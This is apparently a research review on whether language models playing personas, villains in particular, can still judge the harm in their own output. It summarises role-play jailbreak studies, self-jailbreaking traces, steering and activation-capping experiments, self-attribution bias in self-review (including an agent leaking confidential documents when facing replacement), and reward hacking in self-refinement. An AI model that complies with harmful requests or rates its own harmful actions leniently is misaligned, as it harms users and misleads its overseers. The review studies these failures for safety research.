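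Leaving out GPT-OSS-20B, the model that refused, also narrows the paper's range for risk awareness from 54–93% to 54–66%. These figures are the share of traces that include a statement of the harm. The other three models usually complied.

This conflicts with the headline claim. The table must cover every villain case, including refusals, because GPT-OSS-20B complied in only about four cases and no fraction of four comes to 17.2%. Qwen3-32b complied in 86 of its 100 villain cases and stated the harm in 66. Even if it complied in all 66, that would be only 77% of its successful jailbreaks, so it can't have stated the harm first in 92% of them. The upper limits for the other two models are similar.

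In more than half of the jailbreaks that succeeded on Qwen3-32b and DeepSeek-v3.2, the model stated the harm in its reasoning trace and complied anyway. For Qwen3-8b, the share could be as low as 38%. In the remaining cases, the trace doesn't mention harm, so it is unclear whether the model encoded it.

### Who is making the excuse?

In Bandura's theory, moral justification means presenting harmful conduct as serving a higher purpose, as when a bomber claims to be defending his people. Qin and colleagues change this considerably, using the term to mean justifying harm as a way of staying true to the persona. The model has just received an instruction to play the character, so a trace containing "I should stay in character" may do little more than repeat that instruction. A rate of 92% could mean that moral excuse-making is widespread, or only that models mention their instructions before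 following them.

The wording of this excuse matters for self-critique because it may show whether the Assistant or the character is writing the reasoning. Suppose the trace in the aunt's case reads, "This is financial abuse, but I'm playing a swindler, so I should answer as he would." A swindler wouldn't write that, because he doesn't think of himself as a role. It sounds more like an actor playing him. If most of the traces read this way, something close to the Assistant is still writing the reasoning and has decided to let the swindler write the answer. A review request might then bring the Assistant back easily. But the published rates don't separate this kind of excuse from arguments based on the character's own goals, such as "this will make me rich", because the judge's question covers both, and the second kind could come from the swindler himself.

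The excuse that nobody gets hurt in a story was rare, appearing in 3% to 8% of villain traces from the three models that usually complied. This is mildly encouraging for reviews of pasted transcripts, where that excuse is more likely to persist than an appeal to loyalty.

The model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, so it is judging the request rather than its own output, and it still has a task to complete. When the user later asks "was that acceptable?", the task is over and the model may have less reason to make excuses. It may also have more reason, because it now has its own answer to defend. MD-Trace has no second turn, so it can't show which is true.

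### Does the excuse cause the compliance?

If the excuse is what gets a model to comply, a reviewer that doesn't accept it should judge the output correctly. But removing the excuse may change nothing if the model would comply without it.

Qin and colleagues hid the final answers and asked a judge to predict from the reasoning trace alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right 93.5% of the time, which they take to mean that the traces are more than explanations after the fact. The result shows that the traces and answers usually agree, but a trace could still predict the answer if the model's compliance was already determined before it wrote any reasoning.

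The excuse also seems to matter less than its frequency suggests. Qwen3-8b's traces argued from loyalty in 93.9% of villain cases, but the model complied in only 73.5%. The excuse therefore appeared without compliance in at least a fifth of villain cases, which means it appeared in at least three-quarters of refusals. Since it is nearly as common when the model refuses as when it complies, it can't explain the difference between the two. Llama 3.1 70B writes no reasoning trace, yet its compliance was 41 points higher for egoists than for flawed-but-good characters. A model can evidently act like an egoist without first writing down an excuse.

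More generally, researchers dispute whether traces reveal the real cause of an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, cite earlier findings that traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that some models commit to an answer early and then generate text that only looks like deliberation. Their own experiments suggest that traces may be a little more informative than that. They gave personality descriptions to two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which complied with 15% to 18% of harmful requests. The safer model recalled safety policies and corrected itself more often in its traces, and longer reasoning alone did not seem to account for the difference. Li and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and two models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

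### Similar excuses without a character

Models also reason their way into complying with harmful requests without being asked to play a character. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied models further trained on harmless reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and coding. They gave these models 313 plainly harmful requests with no persona and no attempt at deception. The models complied with 60% to 95% of such requests, up from fewer than 5% before the reasoning training.

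In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, the trace contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model reasons its way around its own safety training. For example, one model was asked how to steal shoppers' card details. Its trace first described this as a serious crime, then raised the possibility that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user had not suggested this. The model then answered. More than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

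Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found a similar pattern using 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed (93.7% for DeepSeek-R1), the model had recognised the harm and then overridden its own judgement. Yong and Bach's plain requests make the cleaner comparison, because WildJailbreak tests resistance to jailbreaks and some of its prompts may use role-play.

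Reasoning models state the harm and then comply even without a character, so some of the cases that Qin and colleagues attribute to role-play might have happened anyway. But the character does explain whether compliance rises or falls. Qwen3-32b complied far less as Superman and far more as Voldemort than with no character, and a general tendency to rely on excuses can't account for both.

Playing a character also seems to change how a model justifies its answer. Models playing villains mostly appealed to the role. In Mao and colleagues' cases, by contrast, the model most often assumed that adding a warning made it acceptable to answer (57% to 59% of cases, depending on the model). In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's intentions as harmless. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling harmful reasoning, also lists charitable guesses about the user separately from adopting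 a persona.

Asking for a second opinion in a new chat removes the role, and with it the appeal to loyalty, but not the tendency to imagine a harmless user. A model reviewing the advice about the aunt's savings can still suppose that the person asking is a fraud investigator.

### What happens when someone removes the excuse

Yong and Bach also ran the causal test that MD-Trace lacks. They used the internal state of a small model, s1.1-7B, to measure its tendency to comply and how harmful it judged the request to be. In 102 hand-labelled cases, they stopped the model at an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged.

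Yong and Bach found that an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacement sentences barely changed either score (−0.2 and +0.1). In this model, excuses therefore seem to lower the perceived harm of the request, at least by this measure.

If excuses about a role work the same way, they could affect a later review when the software keeps the trace in the context. The reviewer would see the excuse along with the advice and might start from a lower estimate of the harm. Deleting the trace before asking for a verdict would be a simple precaution and easy to test.

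However, a model can make an excuse in its reasoning trace and still refuse, as Qwen3-8b did when playing a villain. When Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of the safe answers from their safety-trained model had an excuse in the trace.

They also tested several of the reasoning models by adding an instruction after each harmful request to say whether the request was safe or unsafe. The models correctly answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time, even though they complied with most of the same requests when simply asked to respond. This supports the rival argument from the previous section, that a model behaves differently when asked for a judgement than when asked for help. However, the models were judging someone else's requests rather than their own answers, and they weren't playing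 a character.

### Models play villains badly

Other research suggests that models don't take on a bad character completely, in which case there may be less for the reviewer to inherit. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, created the dataset from which Qin and colleagues drew their characters. They asked 18 models to act out scenes as 800 characters, 200 at each moral level, and had language models mark each performance for inconsistencies with the character. The score was

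S = 5 − 0.5·D − 0.1·Dₘ + 0.15·T,

where D is the total of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single deduction and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates longer performances for having more chances to go wrong.

Models scored an average of 3.21 when playing paragons, 3.14 for flawed-but-good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness and so makes it harder to play someone deceitful. In support, they report that models lost more points on average for negative traits such as hypocrisy and selfishness than for positive ones.

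Their own figures complicate this explanation. Among the ten most common traits, loyalty had higher penalties than cruelty or manipulativeness, though safety training presumably doesn't discourage loyalty. Perhaps some traits are hard to act, or tend to belong to complicated characters.

A model's poor performance as a villain doesn't show that the Assistant survives underneath the character and would still judge well if asked. In one scene, Yi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to play two scheming rulers who try to outwit each other, and it had them trade insults and threats instead. The acting was bad, but the characters were no kinder. A model could play the swindler just as crudely, with bluster and no charm, and still tell the user to keep the aunt away from her sister.

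Because both studies use the same four levels, it is possible to compare acting with compliance.

| Character's moral level | Average acting score, Yi and colleagues | Harmful compliance by Qwen3-32b, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Paragon | 3.21 | 16% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 27% |
| Egoist | 2.71 | 84% |
| Villain | 2.62 | 86% |

Harmful compliance rises most sharply at the same step where the acting score falls most. If poor acting were a sign that the Assistant's values still governed the model's behaviour, compliance should stay low where the acting gets worse. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but it doesn't support the idea that a model is safe when it plays a villain unconvincingly.

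The results don't show that the model's judgement is bad either. Both columns measure its performance in the role, and neither study had the model evaluate that performance.

### Opinions that a persona hardly changes

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to answer two standard psychological questionnaires about morals and values in character. Each model answered each questionnaire as 200 different people, with randomly chosen ages, jobs, religions, countries and other traits, using a six-point scale.

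To measure how far the answers for a given moral dimension d clustered together, they used an inertia index,

I(d) = 1 − H(p_d) / log₂ 6,

where p_d is the distribution of answers over the six options and H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The index is 0 if the answers are spread evenly over all six options and 1 if they are all the same. An even split between two options gives about 0.61.

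The index was 0.46 for questions about harm and 0.50 for questions about fairness, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and purity. For harm and fairness, about 90% of the answers fell on two neighbouring options. Lee and colleagues also compared the answers with the models' answers without a persona. In all seven models, the personas changed opinions about harm and fairness least.

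This seems to be strong evidence for the rival argument. The model judges harm in roughly the same way whatever persona it adopts, so a reviewer in character might do so too.

The personas gave the models little reason to answer differently about harm. A divorced farm manager in Italy and a retired clerk in Peru probably both think it's wrong to hurt a defenceless animal, so a model that gives the same answer for both may be playing them accurately. Lee and colleagues suggest that training has fixed the models' values on harm, but agreement among the people portrayed would produce the same results. Separating the two explanations would require personas who disagree about harm, such as the villains in MD-Trace. Lee and colleagues say they did not test jailbreak prompts.

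The order of the questionnaire items also had some effect on the scores. When the researchers randomised it for 60 personas, the models' relative emphasis on harm fell from 0.60 to 0.14 on the study's scale, and the fairness score changed from negative to positive. They describe the overall orientation as stable, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two versions. That description seems generous given how much these two scores changed.

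### Asking the villains

MD-Trace shows villains acting badly, and the inertia study shows ordinary people with ordinary opinions about harm. Neither shows what a model's villains would say about harm if asked. *RoleCDE* (2026) comes closer. It gives a model a character whose core value conflicts with three conventional ones, then poses a dilemma in which the model must choose between them. An evaluator also marks whether the model weighed both sides or only followed the role. This mark matters for self-critique because it separates a swindler who worries about an aunt before choosing the money from one who never mentions her. But the model is still choosing what the character should do, and a character can do what he knows is wrong, so the choice doesn't show how he judges the harm.

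Researchers could test this directly by asking the characters in MD-Trace the inertia study's questions about harm, then asking each one to rate the harm in the answer it has just given. If Voldemort rated cruelty as harmless on the questionnaire and approved of his own advice, that would suggest the model was judging by the character's values throughout. If he condemned cruelty in general but approved of his own advice, the model would have kept its general view of harm but failed to apply it to its own answer. The cause might then be self-attribution bias rather than the character.

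## What is measured inside the model during role-play

When a model complies with a harmful request and its reasoning trace doesn't mention harm, reading more of its output can't settle whether it encoded the harm. Researchers with the model's weights can instead examine the numbers it computes as it processes text.

### Activations, directions and differences of means

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called its activation at that layer. The activation depends only on the token and those before it. The activation at the last word of the request about the aunt's savings can therefore reflect the whole request and any earlier instruction to play a swindler.

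An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to a change in meaning. A simple way to find such a direction is to take a difference of means. Researchers average the activations for many harmful requests, then subtract the average for many harmless ones. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would track harm.

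Any two sets of text have different mean activations, even if they differ only in length. To test whether a direction affects what the model does, researchers use steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, and check whether the output changes.

### Harm and refusal in different places

Earlier work had found a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses, and researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. It compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last chat-template token before the answer.

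The most informative requests were harmful ones that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the model's internal representations of the accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the average for harmful requests, and those of the refused harmless requests were mostly closer to the average for harmless ones. At the last template marker the pattern reversed, and the representations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The model therefore seems to encode harm mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly at the last template marker.

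Zhao and colleagues then added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

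That last result is directly relevant to self-critique because answering the added question is a small review. Suppressing the refusal signal did not impair the model's verdict on the request, so a jailbreak that works only by suppressing refusal might leave a later verdict intact. This would fit Yong and Bach's finding that models label requests unsafe and comply with them anyway. In both sets of tests, though, the model had no persona and was judging a request, not its own answer.

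Some jailbreaks do weaken the encoding of harm. Zhao and colleagues classified a request as harmful if its activations were closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. The table shows how often this method classified prompts as harmful when they had got the model to comply.

| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of characters after the request | 100% | 91% | 100% |
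| Request inside a prepared template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Request rephrased to be persuasive | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |

Under the template attacks, which are the closest to role-play, both Llama models still encoded harm in every case, but Qwen2 did so in only about half, at least by this measure. Persuasion often led the models to encode the request as harmless. *HARC* (2026), which proposes training that ties the two directions together, also reports that some classes of jailbreak suppress the harmfulness direction and others the refusal direction. A reviewer may therefore find a weaker internal sign of harm if the user presents the plan for the aunt's money as being for her own good than if the user tells the model to play a swindler.

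### Measuring the safety relay

Chowdhury and colleagues applied this kind of measurement to role-play. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public test sets, and wrote a benign counterpart for each. They put the requests into four role-play scenarios, casting the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence colonel, an operator in a simulated attack exercise or a historian of security breaches. None of these characters is a villain, so the results may not apply to the swindler.

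The wrappers nearly eliminated refusal in all four models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B). Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, but only 0% to 10.4% of the wrapped ones, averaged over the wrappers.

To see what had changed internally, Chowdhury and colleagues took the difference of means between harmful and benign requests twice, once for plain requests (r) and once for wrapped requests (δ). They compared the two with a projection,

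ρ(δ | r) = ⟨δ, r⟩ / (‖r‖² + ε).

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of δ and r and adds the results. The denominator is the squared length of r plus a tiny constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain one along the same direction, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. In the two-number example, r is (4, 0). If role-play changed the contrast to (0.4, 1), the score would be 1.6 / 16, or 0.1.

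They calculated this score at the request and at the assistant header, separately for requests the model still refused and requests where the wrapper removed the refusal. The table gives the ranges across three models for AdvBench, with each score averaged over the last quarter of the layers. Qwen3 is missing because it refused no requests in any wrapper, so there was no refused group to compare.

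| Effect of the wrapper | Score at the request | Score at the assistant header |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Refusal kept | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

The scores at the request are about the same whether or not the model goes on to refuse, but the scores at the header, where the answer begins, are lower when it doesn't refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation and also found it on HarmBench.

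Even when the model refused, role-play removed about 70% of the measured contrast at the header, so a low score there doesn't mean that the model no longer recognises the harm. The scores are also averages over groups of requests. Chowdhury and colleagues caution that the size of a contrast doesn't measure how much information about harm one could still recover from the activations.

### What else could explain the pattern

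In the main comparison, the plain prompts included a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, while the wrapped prompts did not. For the Llama and Qwen models, some of the change could therefore come from removing that message. Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, so its two conditions matched in this respect. Gemma still showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the header where refusal was lost. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on removing the system message, though the evidence comes from only one model.

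The high score at the request is also partly due to how the models work. An activation can't depend on later text, so instructions that come after the request can affect the contrast at the header but not at the request. The persona and some of the scenario come before the request and could still weaken the contrast there, so the high score isn't guaranteed, but it is less surprising than it looks.

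The wrapper's scenario and closing instructions together increased compliance more than the persona did. In a separate experiment that kept the system message constant, Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions on three of the models. On average, the models complied with 13.9% of plain harmful requests. Adding only the persona raised this to 17.7%, while adding the scenario and closing instructions without a persona raised it to 65.8%. With the full wrapper, compliance was 80.2%.

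This seems at odds with Qin and colleagues' finding that instructing Qwen3-32b to play a villain was enough to raise its compliance to 90%. The results probably differ because the role of a villain implies bad values, whereas the role of a colonel mostly specifies a job. The safety-relay measurements are therefore better evidence about a model carrying out a fictional assignment than about one that has taken on a wicked character.

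### Putting the refusal back

If the weak contrast at the header helps cause compliance, restoring it should bring refusal back. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding r − δ, the part of the contrast that role-play had removed, to the activations at the header without changing the prompt. With the best settings, some models went from refusing none of the selected requests to refusing all of them. When the researchers removed the plain contrast from requests without role-play, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them.

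These experiments used the same requests to construct the edits and to test them, so the best results are probably inflated. The repair also worked unevenly. In Qwen3, it raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points in the attack exercise but by only 0.2 points in the military wrapper.

More refusals don't always mean better recognition of harm, since an edit could make the model refuse everything. Related edits that reversed the average effect of adding the scenario came close to this. They raised Gemma's refusals by 74.6 points on harmful requests and 87.4 points on benign ones, and raised Llama's refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points.

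A narrower edit in Llama was more selective. Chowdhury and colleagues identified three attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and replaced their outputs with the ones they produce when the same request is given without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of benign requests changed by at most 0.4 points. This edit may be more selective than steering because steering adds the same numbers for every request, while the replacement outputs come from the particular request and can reflect whether it is harmful. But only 14.3% of the benign answers were useful before the edit, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the edit preserves ordinary help.

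### Distance from the Assistant

The safety relay concerns how a model handles harm, but gives little information about which character it is playing. Some researchers look for directions that correspond to character. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy and can be used to monitor or steer a model. In their own study, they looked for the main ways whole characters differ.

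Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. Researchers averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical or theatrical characters at one end and roles such as analyst or consultant at the other. The default Assistant was close to the analyst and consultant end.

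Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as another difference of means, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles the model fully assumed. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen. After steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

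Models can also drift along the axis without being told to play a role. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one case, Qwen answered questions about AI consciousness cautiously at first, but later called the user, whose relatives were worried, a "pioneer of the new kind of mind".

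Distance from the Assistant made harmful replies more likely, but the character the model was playing also mattered. The demon and the angel were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. A model's position on the axis while it reviews output would therefore show whether it was still in a role, but not whether that role had bad values.

To hold models near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. They set a minimum, τ, for an activation's component along the axis and corrected any activation that fell below it:

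h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the Assistant Axis. If the component ⟨h, v⟩ is at least τ, the formula leaves h unchanged. Otherwise it adds enough of v to raise the component to τ.

Capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their overall performance on four capability tests. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the capping settings using the same kind of jailbreak, so the reduction might be smaller on new attacks. They did not ask the capped models to review an earlier answer.

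### Where a review request might move the model

Two of Lu and colleagues' results support the rival argument that a request for review returns the model to its Assistant persona. First, "evaluator" and "reviewer" were among the roles closest to the Assistant end of the axis. Second, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply.

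The main conversations behind the second result did not instruct the model to play a character, and such an instruction might keep a model in character. But in a separate conversation, the user told Qwen to be an information broker who dealt in insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the Assistant persona, while requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. Qwen had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but after enough requests for ordinary explanations, it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. This is only one conversation, but the return took several turns, so a single question asking a model to review its output may not be enough to bring it back.

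The wording of that question could also push the model away from the Assistant persona. Models stayed near that persona when given bounded tasks, but moved away from it when pressed to reflect on their own processes. Asking the model to check the advice about the aunt for financial abuse is a bounded task, whereas asking "Why did you really say that?" calls for self-reflection and might move it further into character.

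### What a reviewer could recover

When the model reviews its output in the same conversation, the request and everything before it are unchanged. Later text can't alter earlier activations, so those at the request are the same as when the model first read it. If they encoded harm then, that information is still available when the model begins its verdict, even after a page of the swindler's advice.

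It is unclear whether the model uses its information about harm when it judges its own answer. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the header before the first answer, when the model was about to carry out the assignment. A review has its own header, which follows the model's answer and a new question. That question may bring the information about harm back into use, as the direct question about harm seemed to do for Zhao and colleagues' models, or the role-play instructions may weaken that information's influence again.

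The model reviewing the exchange has to judge the reply as well as the request, because a harmless request can get a harmful reply. For example, a model playing a swindler could answer an innocent question about helping an aunt with her bank letters by explaining how to steal from her. The relevant activations are then the ones at the reply's tokens. *HARC* includes these activations in its training method, but it aims to make models refuse more reliably rather than to test their verdicts.

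Researchers could test this by writing one harmful and one benign reply to the swindler's conversation and asking the model to review each. They would measure the contrast inside the model between the two reviews, at the header of the verdict, and record what the model wrote. If the contrast was weak and the model approved of the harmful reply, the relay probably failed again at the review. If the contrast was strong and the model still approved, it was more likely excusing the harm or answering as the swindler.

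## The same output reviewed in the same conversation and in a new one

If the model reviews the swindler's advice leniently, the persona may not be the cause, because models without a persona also show self-attribution bias. The size of that bias matters because any effect of the persona is in addition to it.

### One patch in three positions

Khullar and colleagues measured this most directly, by having models rate the same work in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the work is in an earlier assistant turn and the user then asks for a rating, as when the user asks the swindler whether his advice was acceptable. The baseline format puts the work in a user turn of a new conversation, by default with no indication of who wrote it. Self-attribution bias appears as more favourable ratings in the first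 two formats than in the baseline.

The paper gives the number of models as ten but names eleven, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven were released in or before August 2025. The tasks resemble jobs that developers give to AI agents. In one, models wrote patches (proposed changes to code) for real software problems from the SWE-bench collection, then rated how correct each patch was. Each problem comes with tests, so the researchers could check which patches worked.

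In a second coding task, they planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and encouraged insecure shortcuts. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these comments, so every patch had a security flaw. Models then rated each patch's risk or decided whether to approve it.

In other tasks, models operated a computer. In 200 prepared scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, the model rated the risk of a scripted action. In a simulated office, an AI assistant facing replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

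### Sorting good patches from bad

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that the reviewer rated a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests higher than a randomly chosen one that failed, with a tie counting as half. A reviewer that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
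|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | About 1 in 100 |
| Same conversation, next turn | 0.92 | About 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | About 11 in 100 |

The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If a model rated everything it wrote two points higher, its AUROC would stay the same, and a developer could correct for the inflation by raising the pass mark. The fall to 0.89 means that ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so a higher pass mark can't fully correct the problem.

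These figures are about whether code works. The researchers had no comparable answer key for the harm tasks, so they could only compare one rating with another.

### Approvals and reversals

On the insecure patches, where every approval is a mistake, presenting a patch as the model's own work made approval five times as likely in one setting. The largest single changes were in the simulated office. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

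In some computer-use cases, the model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. Khullar and colleagues understandably left these cases out of the comparison, since there was no proper rating to compare. But a model that denies it would do such a thing has in a sense recognised the harm, so the remaining cases probably make the models look somewhat more lenient than they were overall.

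*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers forced them to click it than when they judged the click in isolation. The bias evidently occurs even when the model didn't choose the action, which matters for role-play because the user usually chooses the character.

### Own work and borrowed work

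The bias was generally strongest for on-policy work, meaning work the reviewing model had written itself. It often shrank or vanished when another model's patch was placed in the reviewing model's assistant turn. In the code-correctness task, the AUROC for patches from another model was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats.

The paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating here. According to the main text, it was Claude Sonnet 4, but according to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's code. If the caption is right, the difference between ratings of a model's own patches and ratings of another model's patches is partly due to the change of reviewer. The table's comparison between formats doesn't have this problem, because the model rated only its own work there.

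Some results did not fit the pattern. Models gave lenient ratings in the prepared computer scenarios even though they had not generated the actions. Presenting prepared essays on ethical questions as the model's own made seven of ten models harsher on average, by as much as 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B.

If researchers write the swindler's reply by hand and insert it as an assistant turn, the model may not treat the reply as its own. This is a convenient way to test in-character review, but it could miss much of the leniency that a real conversation would produce.

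### Saying who wrote it, and thinking for longer

Khullar and colleagues tested whether telling a model "you wrote this" makes it more lenient. In new conversations, they attributed an insecure patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody in particular, and changed nothing else. A given model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. The ratings fell much further when the model had generated the patch earlier in the same conversation.

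A user who opens a new chat can probably say where the advice came from without biasing the review. It's unclear whether telling a model in the original chat that another model wrote its earlier reply would make it stricter, because the researchers varied the stated author only when the patch was in a user turn.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated insecure code, a larger budget for hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though in some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning traces grew longer. Khullar and colleagues suggest that a long trace may make the whole exchange less like the model's own output.

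A commenter on Khullar and colleagues' LessWrong summary wondered how much of the effect comes from having the work in the context twice and how much from the process that produced it. Repetition alone would presumably favour borrowed patches too, but those gained little.

### How much is left for the persona to explain

Khullar and colleagues assigned no character, so a study of in-character review has to subtract the leniency they found.

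Suppose a model rates the plan for the aunt's savings 9 out of 10 for harm in a new conversation, but only 2 when it reviews the plan as the swindler. Suppose it also gives equally harmful advice as the Assistant and rates that advice 6 in the same conversation. Ordinary self-attribution then accounts for three of the seven points between the first two ratings, leaving four to attribute to the persona. These numbers are invented, and the two effects may not simply add up. For example, a model playing a swindler who is proud of his work might be more candid about the harm than it would be as the Assistant.

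### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, someone always asked for a verdict. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked at whether models correct an error when nobody asks. Tsui placed the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The self-correction blind spot compares the two:

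blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's mistake and 28% of the time after the same mistake in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. That is close to the 64.5% average Tsui found across 14 open models without reasoning training. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the drop, since these models could correct the same mistakes when the user made them.

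Those errors were planted. When Tsui showed models errors that models had made themselves, presented in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many they could have caught, because a model may lack the knowledge to spot the rest. Moving the text to a new conversation may therefore not help much with mistakes that were not planted. The swindler's advice is probably more like a planted error, since Yong and Bach's results suggest that models usually recognise when a request is harmful.

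Tsui traces the blind spot to ordinary chat-training sets, which contain almost no replies in which the speaker stops and corrects himself. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that contain such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Without any training, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

In two small models, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that separates an error in the model's turn from the same error in the user's. Steering against this direction made the models correct their own replies more often. At the strongest setting, Llama occasionally wrote a new assistant header before the correction, as if its earlier reply had become a message from the user. The word "Wait", which also prompts self-correction, barely moved the activations along this direction, so self-correction seems to work through at least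 two separate mechanisms.

Models with reasoning training had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on their own errors. This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help, but the difference may come from the tasks. A model that reasons can redo a sum and notice that the answer has changed, but it has nothing to recalculate when it rates risk.

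### When author and judge share a history

Some systems try to separate author and judge by giving the same model different instructions for each role. In iterative self-refinement, one copy writes, another scores the result and suggests changes, and the first revises. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this over five rounds of revision on 23 college application essays, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. Paid human judges scored the essays by the same criteria as the model judge.

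When GPT-3.5 judged the revised essays, it gave them far higher scores than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which read each essay without the preceding discussion, gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could evidently score the essays sensibly, but it did so less well when it had taken part in the exchange.

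Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores drifted away from the human scores. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was too small to distinguish from chance. The drift appeared even when both saw only one round, so a long context can't fully explain it.

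Pan and colleagues think that two copies of a model with the same context tend to misread the criteria in the same way. If the judge were instead rewarding the author for following its earlier suggestions, a judge that saw three rounds should have inflated its scores whatever the author saw. The study used only 23 essays, so it could have missed a smaller gap in the other settings. GPT-4 showed less of the problem.

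### Taking the model's earlier replies away

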